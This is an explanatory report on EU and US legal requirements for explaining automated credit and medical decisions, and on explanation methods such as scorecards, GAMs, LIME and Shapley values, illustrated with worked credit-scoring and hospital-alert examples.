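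The company then told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information. She had received a score that suggested very good credit and a statement that the company had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but neither explained the refusal. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to tell her.

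An expert for the Vienna court had recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice put more emphasis on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough by itself, since most people could not follow either. The company also can't refuse on the ground that its calculation is complicated.

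The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A bank, for example, might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been €300 a month higher. The purpose is to let people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons.

The important words for a card writer are "actually applied". A bank that sends applicants a clear but inaccurate explanation has not told them what happened to their data. If the explanation comes from a post-hoc method, the bank needs the model card to include how faithful that method proved to be.

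Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal. A controller that wants to protect part of the information must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal the controller's or a third party's trade secret. A bank that buys its scoring model should therefore agree in the contract what the vendor will disclose and to whom.

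The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes how the Court widened this category in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. An automated score now counts as a decision if it plays a determining role in what somebody else decides. The rule still applies when a loan officer always follows the score, but probably not when a doctor examines the patient and makes up her own mind.

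### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the decisions that this limit excludes. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can't use Article 86 where other EU law already gives her the same right.

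The right under Article 86 can apply even when a human makes the decision. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body that uses an algorithm to select people for fraud investigation by officials. The GDPR right will often not apply to the people selected, but Article 86 could.

It is unclear how much the deployer must explain. Hospes and colleagues note that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide its interpretation, since both concern explanations that must be "meaningful". BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons when they refuse a request. The comparison with the judgment makes sense for the credit score, but Article 86 also covers the decision-making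 procedure in which the score is used. A bank might have to tell an applicant that its loan officer weighed the score against her payment history and a recent change of job.

The patient with the 0.50 score may have neither right. The GDPR right probably doesn't apply because her doctor decides on treatment, and Article 86 doesn't cover an alert that is high-risk only as a medical device. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is also limited to Annex III. She can still ask for the score under the GDPR's general right of access, because it is her personal data.

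### When the duties begin

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were late.

As amended, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 6, 11, 13, 14 and 26. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product law. According to Cooley, a type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Such systems must still comply by August 2, 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. A private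 hospital that already uses the alert could therefore wait indefinitely for instructions that meet Article 13, so it would do better to ask for the same information in its contract.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it still applies from the general starting date of August 2, 2026. It is less certain whether anyone can use it yet.

The argument that the right to an explanation applies immediately rests on the wording of Article 113, which lists the postponed provisions and omits Article 86. Lawmakers could have added it when they rewrote that list. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), also stresses that the general date has not moved and that the Omnibus postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system. Anyone can already consult Annex III, and a bank can explain its own decision without waiting for the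 provider's documents.

The opposing argument is that Article 86 applies but does not yet cover any systems. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes systems on the Annex III list high-risk, has been postponed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page. Article 6 also contains the exemptions, so if the right took effect immediately, it would cover some systems now that would become exempt in December 2027. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* fits this interpretation. It lists the rules for Annex III systems as starting in December 2027 and does not mention the right to an explanation among the changes of August 2026.

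The argument from Article 6 is more convincing, because without that article no rule in force makes an Annex III system high-risk. If the argument is correct, Article 86 has had no practical effect so far. Two requests to the Court of Justice invoke Article 86, but they may not resolve the matter. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Sofia court asks whether a mobile phone customer is entitled to know which algorithm calculated the bills, and whether a judge can demand the source code. In C-245/25, as reproduced by EU Law Radar, a court asks whether an expert's check of an automated result would satisfy the right. Smith wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026), that neither could yet succeed under Article 86. Both requests predate August 2026, and phone bills are not an obvious Annex III use.

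### The missing standards

Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a European standard, providers that follow the standard can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. Parts of a draft series called prEN 18229 cover logging and human oversight.

CEN, the European standards committee, put the part on logging, its *AI trustworthiness framework*, out for comment on May 28, 2026, and lists May 30, 2027 as the publication date. The draft has a clause on instructions for use. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and trace its source. On a hospital ward, that might take longer than the six months in Article 26.

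The part on human oversight is at a similar stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for comment until October 7, 2026. Neither part is specifically a transparency standard, so a provider writing instructions today must rely mainly on the wording of Article 13.

### From model card to instructions for use

A good card can supply much of the material for items (b)(i), (ii), (v) and (vi), which cover purpose, accuracy, results by group and data. If it has a section on explanations, as MEASURE 2.9 suggests, it can also contribute to items (b)(iv) and (vii). The provider can reuse these passages if the card describes the version on sale and gives results for the threshold the product uses.

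Item (b)(ii) concerns the accuracy of the whole system, not only the model. For example, if the card's figures come from patients with complete readings, and the alert fills in missing readings with typical values, the alert may be less accurate on the ward than those figures suggest. A company that buys a model and builds an alert around it has to test the alert, even if the model's developer has published an excellent card.

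Other items, such as the oversight measures and the logs, are not part of a model card, so the company that sells the system has to write those parts of the instructions. It should also check that the instructions agree with the card, since a hospital that finds different thresholds in the two will have to follow the instructions.

An applicant whom a bank refuses needs to know which of her data the bank used and why they led to the refusal, so the bank cannot answer her by sending the model card.

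## What United States rules require in lending and health care

Since 1976, federal law in the United States has entitled refused credit applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision. A bank can't meet this duty by giving the applicant a model card. The country has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, and NIST's framework is voluntary. The duties that bind lenders and hospitals come mostly from older laws on credit, medical devices and health records. Regulators loosened several of the related rules and guidance documents in 2025 and 2026.

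### The right to reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires a lender to give reasons when it takes "adverse action", such as refusing an application or cutting one customer's credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply.

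The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B rules out two easy answers: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she did not reach a qualifying score. "You scored 175 and we require 200" may be perfectly true, but it is not a lawful reason. The regulation's official commentary adds some detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
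- The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice must include it.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.

The American duty is therefore narrower than the one the Court of Justice described in the Dun & Bradstreet case. An American lender can give "length of residence" as a reason for refusing credit without saying how many more years the applicant would have needed.

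The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relies on a credit bureau's score to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the bureau's score. If the lender's own model also uses income, the reasons for the refusal may differ, so copying the bureau's list into the notice is risky.

### What the CFPB said about complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, addressed machine learning in two circulars. In the press release for the first, CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that using a model may itself break the law if the model is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone.

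In a footnote to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A lender therefore needed evidence that an explanation accurately reflected the model before putting it in a notice.

The second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), covers the sample notices in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. Lenders may not tick the nearest box if it doesn't accurately describe their reason. The Bureau considered that if an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, the lender probably could not lawfully give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it believed that people in her profession tend to earn less. Similarly, a lender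 that cuts a credit limit because of what a customer bought would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau reasoned that guidance going beyond the law was unlawful, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce compliance burdens. Anyone citing Circular 2023-03 should first check its status in a current list, such as Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

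Withdrawing a circular did not change ECOA's requirements, since neither circular could add to them. Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons, and a refused applicant can sue under the Act whatever the Bureau's priorities are. But lenders and applicants no longer have a clear official statement about post-hoc explanations. Regulation B does not mention such explanations, so a court would have to rely on the general requirement that the stated factors be the ones the lender actually scored.

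### Turning a score into reasons

Suppose that a lender's model awards points for five factors and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 200. An applicant scores 175. The commentary lets lenders choose among methods for picking the reasons and describes two of them. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The other compares them with the average for all applicants. Under either method, the factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. With invented figures, the comparison looks like this:

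| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 62 | 32 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 42 | 17 | 45 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 38 | 3 | 60 | 25 |
| Income compared with repayments | 45 | 40 | none | 55 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 35 | none | 48 | 8 |
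| Total | 175 | 205 | | 270 | |

Both methods rank the share of her credit limit in use as the first reason. The second reason is the length of her credit history under one method and her recent applications under the other. Both answers are lawful and neither is a mistake, but they would lead her to do different things. A model card for a credit model should therefore state which comparison the lender's reasons are based on.

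Fixing the main reason also doesn't guarantee approval. If she paid down her cards until she matched the people just above the pass mark on that factor, she would gain 20 points and reach 195, still five points short. People often read a list of reasons as a list of things to fix, so a lender that wants to be helpful has to work out separately what would have changed the decision.

This arithmetic is easy because each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on the applicant's debts, so the lender needs a method such as Shapley values to divide the score among the inputs. The resulting table looks the same, but each figure now depends on the method's assumptions. The lender then has to group the inputs, put them into words and check whether the model's score determined the decision, and can make mistakes at each step.

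Grouping related inputs can change which reasons a notice lists. Suppose the model had three inputs for credit history (the ages of the oldest account, the newest account and the average account) and that these accounted for 7, 7 and 6 of the 20 points in the last column. Ranked separately, they would all fall behind income and missed payments. A notice with four reasons would then omit credit history, although it counted against the applicant more than income and missed payments combined.

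The wording of a stated reason can mislead even when the model's inputs are ranked correctly. Lenders usually keep a table that assigns a standard phrase to each input, and a new model may use inputs that the old phrases don't fit. For example, "purchasing history" is too general a phrase for an input that measures how often somebody shops at discount stores, by the reasoning the CFPB gave in 2023.

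Finally, the model may have had nothing to do with the refusal. If the lender automatically turns down anyone with a recent bankruptcy, bankruptcy is the reason, however badly the applicant scored on other factors. The model's developer may not know about this rule. A card can give the comparison group, how the inputs are grouped, the phrase for each group of inputs and the results of fidelity tests, but the lender has to add its own rules.

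### Model risk guidance for banks

ECOA entitles an applicant to the reasons a bank refused her, but not to the bank's evidence that its model works. For fifteen years, SR 11-7 covered that evidence. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued this guidance in April 2011, long before most banks used machine learning, and it applied to any quantitative model.

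SR 11-7 called for banks to document a model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. A good model card does much the same, although a bank's file would usually be much longer. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge to find the model's weaknesses and the authority to get them fixed.

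To validate a model, the bank examined whether its design made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default, for example, the bank would check how many defaulted. For a model bought from a vendor, the bank was to ask for test results, limitations and evidence about the design. If the vendor kept some of this secret, the bank had to rely more on its own tests.

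On April 17, 2026, the banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance has a smaller audience, since the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

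The larger change may be in enforcement. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third regulator involved, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than law, but banks and their service providers had relied on it heavily, according to Orrick. A bank that skips a validation report can now expect no criticism for departing from the guidance itself.

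The consultancy Patomak explains in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the new guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones. It therefore applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot that summarises applications for a loan officer. ECOA makes no such distinction, so if the chatbot's summary leads to a refusal, the bank must still give the applicant the real reasons, and it will need some kind of documentation to find them.

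### When a clinician can check the recommendation herself

In health care, a developer's duties depend first on whether its software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision support software from that definition. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions about care, and not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

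Under this test, software must explain its output to avoid regulation as a device. A program that recommends a drug could pass if it shows the guideline and the patient's lab results, because a doctor can then follow the same steps. She couldn't do that if the program showed only a number such as "0.50".

In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its logic and the data behind it. It also recommended showing relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. The nurse could then see whether her 0.50 was calculated using a filled-in blood pressure. The FDA loosened parts of the guidance in January 2026, but the agency cannot change the statutory test.

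The hospital alert would probably still be a device. It analyses repeated measurements of vital signs, and the nurse may have only minutes to respond. The 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because users have too little time to check its reasoning.

Adding an explanation to the screen would not necessarily help. If a post-hoc explanation is unfaithful to the model, the nurse could agree with every reason in it without reviewing the basis of the score. A developer that relies on the exemption needs to know how faithful its explanations are, even though the FDA will not check them before sale.

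### The FDA's principles and its sample card

A manufacturer whose software is a medical device must meet the FDA's labelling rules. If only professionals may use the device, the labelling must include the hazards and precautions they need to know to use it safely. These rules predate machine learning and do not specifically require an explanation of a model's output.

The FDA and the regulators of Canada and the United Kingdom published more specific but nonbinding principles in June 2024. They describe transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including patients. This information covers the device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The phrase "when available" allows for a model whose logic nobody can describe. The regulators also consider when and where the information appears. For instance,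 a warning about old readings may be more useful beside the score than in a manual. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance* (Chen, 2026), a guide for manufacturers, maps the principles to the documents a company submits and the labels it writes.

The FDA went further in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft on what manufacturers should submit and tell users. It recommends that labelling explain the model's inputs and outputs, how much of the task the device automates, how well it performs and where it is known to fail. One appendix covers usability testing, another contains an example model card, and a third shows a card inside a 510(k) summary. A 510(k) is an application to sell a device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA publishes the summaries, so a hospital could read such a card before talking to the vendor.

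Manufacturers may present the information differently from the sample card. The draft is not in force, and the FDA still labelled it "Not for Implementation" in July 2026, according to the consultancy Innolitics (2026). Innolitics considers the draft useful for planning, and advises companies whose device contains several models to describe each one and show how they combine into the final output. For the hospital alert, the manufacturer might separately describe the model that fills in missing readings and the model that computes the score.

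A device can change after the FDA has cleared it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make certain planned changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. These plans include labelling or notification requirements for the changes. If the hospital's vendor retrains its model under such a plan, the hospital should get a revised model card at the same time.

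### The 31 source attributes

The US legal requirement that comes closest to a compulsory model card is about to disappear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

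Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified health software that offers a predictive tool to provide 31 "source attributes" about the tool. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), divides these attributes into nine groups.

| Group | Attributes | Example for the hospital alert |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | A score from 0 to 1 for deterioration within 24 hours |
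| Purpose | 4 | For nurses on general adult wards; informs their judgement |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Not for children |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Uses age but not race |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer looked for bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the alert at another hospital, and how |
| Performance | 5 | Sensitivity in the developer's data and elsewhere |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often somebody checks accuracy on local patients |
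| Updates | 2 | Retraining once a year |

The list is stricter than NIST's template, whose default profile makes results by patient group optional, but it has gaps. None of its 31 attributes gives the reasons for an individual patient's score. For external validation and some other items, a developer could comply by stating that it had no information. Developers of record software had to fill in the list only for tools they supplied. In *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), the law firm Crowell & Moring explains that another company's tool could fall outside this requirement even if the tool's output appeared in the record.

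ONC proposed to abolish the attributes in a later rule, HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removed only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still abolished the attributes. It removed the display of the attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

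The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and a few parts follow on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, the attributes remain a condition of certification.

### Was ONC right to remove them?

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also argues that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

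Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the attributes. Some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and investigate its failures. This is a strong reply, because the regulation required access only for "a limited set of identified users". If few clinicians opened the cards, that is a reason to show them something shorter, but it is little evidence of whether a purchasing committee needs all 31 entries.

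Many decision support tools fall outside FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic observes. It concludes that the rule against discrimination is the only federal minimum standard left for them, which slightly overstates the gap. A tool that is exempt because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations must actually let them do so. But the FDA does not examine exempt tools before sale, and the test for exemption does not require performance figures.

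The rule against discrimination requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Hospitals could identify those tools from the source attributes. They keep the duty but lose a standard way to get the information, and a small hospital may have little power to make a vendor provide it.

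Nonalgorithmic also cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that human review raised that share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This is good evidence for recording overrides but weaker evidence for model cards, because officials learned about the problem by checking decisions rather than by reading a description of the model.

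On balance, the case against removing the list is stronger, because ONC could have shortened it or dropped the items that developers most often left empty. Hospitals that want the information will now have to ask for it. The simplest way is to copy the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and require a new set with every version of the model.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the best-known state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The original Act would have required a deployer to tell a person the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how much the AI system contributed to it, and what kinds of data the system used. It would also have required developers to give deployers documentation, and it mentioned model cards as one way to do this.

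Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

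Colorado's new law requires a deployer to give notice before using such a tool and to keep records for three years. The deployer must also explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, according to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026). People can request corrections and meaningful human review. Particle News also reports that the law covers employers and financial institutions and replaces the earlier Act's system-level mandates with duties at the point of decision.

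Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the day the law takes effect. Those rules could affect how much information a deployer needs from its vendor. A company that has 30 days to explain a decision cannot wait for a complaint to learn how its model produces reasons, so it should get a written description of the explanation method and its limitations when it buys the model.

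### Who must explain what, to whom and when

| Source of the duty | Who explains | What | To whom | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Lender | Specific principal reasons | Refused applicant | Generally within 30 days of a complete application, or of her request for reasons | Binding |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lender that used a credit bureau's score | The score and the key factors that lowered it | Refused applicant | When notifying her of the adverse action | Binding |
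| Model risk guidance | Bank | How it manages the risks of its models | Its own managers and supervisors | While the model is in use | Revised in April 2026; not enforceable |
| Device labelling rules | Manufacturer | Intended use, hazards and precautions | Health professionals | With the device | Binding |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Manufacturer | Inputs, outputs, performance and limitations, with an optional model card | The FDA and users | In the application and labelling | Not binding; still a draft in July 2026 |
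| Exemption for decision support | Developer that relies on the exemption | The basis of each recommendation | Health professionals | When the software makes the recommendation | Binding as a condition of the exemption |
| HTI-1 | Developer of certified record software | 31 source attributes | Users with access to them | While it supplies the tool | Ends on December 28, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | Plain-language explanation of an adverse decision | Person affected | Within 30 days of the decision | Starts on January 1, 2027, unless delayed |

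## Choosing how to explain an output

The law mostly lets lenders, hospitals and their suppliers choose how to explain an output. The best starting point is the reader's question. A loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 30% might ask why the risk is so high, what would lower it, how the model works in general, or which past borrowers resemble her.

| Reader's question | Methods | What they produce |
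|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | LIME, SHAP; saliency maps for images | A weight for each input or part of the image |
| What would change it? | Counterfactual explanations | Different inputs that lead to another result |
| How does the model work overall? | Scorecards, decision trees, generalised additive models | The whole calculation in readable form |
| Which past cases resemble this one? | Prototypes, nearest neighbours | Examples from the training data |

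Scorecards, trees and additive models can explain a single output as well, since a reader can follow the calculation for one applicant.

Suppose that a lender's model has two inputs, income and missed payments. The lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant, who has a higher income and no missed payments. The model predicts these default risks:

| | Reference income | Real applicant's income |
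|---|---|---|
| Reference payment record | 10% | 14% |
| Real applicant's missed payments | 18% | 30% |

Changing income alone adds 4 percentage points to the predicted risk and changing missed payments alone adds 8, but changing both adds 20. The extra 8 points come from an interaction, because in this model a low income raises the risk more for someone who has also missed payments. Explanation methods handle those 8 points differently.

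### Models that people can read directly

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts about a person and converts the total into a risk. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes one that an algorithm called RiskSLIM built to predict whether police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. An age of 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and so does a record of at least two arrests. Someone with only those two points has a predicted risk of 73.1%. However, a scorecard's predictions jump at its cutoffs. With the same record, a prisoner released the day after turning 25 would have one point and a predicted risk of 50%.

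A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a prediction. A rule list is a simpler version, which the reader goes down until a rule applies. In Rudin's example, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, the list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS keeps the list short by penalizing each rule. At a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if this cuts the share of wrong predictions in the training data by at least one percentage point. Older methods that choose their questions one at a time may use 200 conditions where five would work as well.

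Even a short path through a decision tree can mislead. Suppose a hospital's tree checks whether a patient is on oxygen, then whether she takes more than 25 breaths a minute, and then raises an alert. If it also raises an alert at that breathing rate for patients who are not on oxygen, the oxygen made no difference. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off interpretable models by hand can contain many unnecessary conditions like this. It proposes having software compute a reason from which no more conditions can be removed, which is quick for decision trees.

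A generalised additive model (GAM) learns a separate curve for each input, reads off the height of each curve for a given person, and adds up the heights. For a risk *p*, the sum usually looks like this:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{missed payments})$$

Here β₀ is a starting value, and f₁ and f₂ are the curves. Using log-odds on the left-hand side keeps the risk between 0 and 100% but makes the contributions harder to read. A contribution of 1 raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%. A card for a GAM should therefore state which scale its contributions use.

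An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also learn a joint effect for a pair of inputs. The credit model needs this because a GAM with only two curves, matched to the predictions of 10%, 14% and 18%, would predict 24% for the real applicant instead of 30%.

Pairs do not capture every pattern, and GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). The joint effects of pairs can also be too irregular to be useful. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret the joint effects in EBMs and similar models or check them against their knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative allows only one smooth hump for each pair and was about as accurate as standard GAMs on six datasets.

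### LIME: a simple stand-in near one case

For a model that is too complex to read, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple stand-in that imitates the model around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that people understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
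2. Create many variations of the case by removing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the model on each variation and record the output.
4. Give more weight to the variations that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that uses only a few of the parts. Its weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

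LIME's results depend on its settings. Suppose it can set each of the credit model's two inputs only to its real or reference value, which gives it four predictions to fit. If it weights them equally, it attributes 8 points to income and 12 to missed payments. The more weight it puts on predictions for inputs close to the real applicant's, the nearer these figures get to 12 and 16. None of these results is a mistake, but a reader who doesn't know the weighting can't tell which one she has.

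The variations are also random, so running LIME twice can produce two different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty. A linear stand-in may fit badly if the model is strongly curved near the case, and it can predict values below 0 or above 100%, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. The choice of parts matters too, since no single patch of an image explains why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the stand-in fits the variations and showing the reader the result.

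### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee based the SHAP method on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and a baseline.

To find the contribution of income, start from the baseline and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Note how far the output moves when income's turn comes, then average over every possible order. The credit model has only two orders:

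| Order | Income adds | Missed payments add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 points (10% to 14%) | 16 points (14% to 30%) | 20 points |
| Missed payments first | 12 points (18% to 30%) | 8 points (10% to 18%) | 20 points |
| Average, the Shapley value | 8 points | 12 points | 20 points |

The general formula for the contribution of input *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

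*F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any group of them without *i*. *f*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The square brackets contain the change in output when *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and with two inputs it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from its inputs, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the baseline and the contributions add up to the output, an absent input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

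The provider still has to choose the baseline. SHAP normally uses the model's average output over a set of reference data rather than the output for a single reference applicant, and a different set can change the explanation completely. Suppose the lender instead used a single reference applicant with the same low income as the real one but no missed payments. The baseline would be 14%, income would contribute nothing, and missed payments would account for all 16 points of the difference.

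An exact calculation for 20 inputs involves more than a million combinations, so SHAP software usually approximates. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but takes its weights from Shapley's theory. Many approximations also treat the inputs as independent. They may then run the model on impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, and use the results to explain an output about a real person.

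### Why a contribution is not a forecast

Raising the applicant's income to the reference level would lower her risk by 12 points, from 30% to 18%, but if she reads that her income contributed 8 points, she may expect a reduction of only 8. The Shapley value is smaller because it averages those 12 points with the 4 points that a low income would add if she had no missed payments. Similarly, returning her missed payments to the reference level would lower her risk by 16 points, to 14%, although their Shapley value is 12 points.

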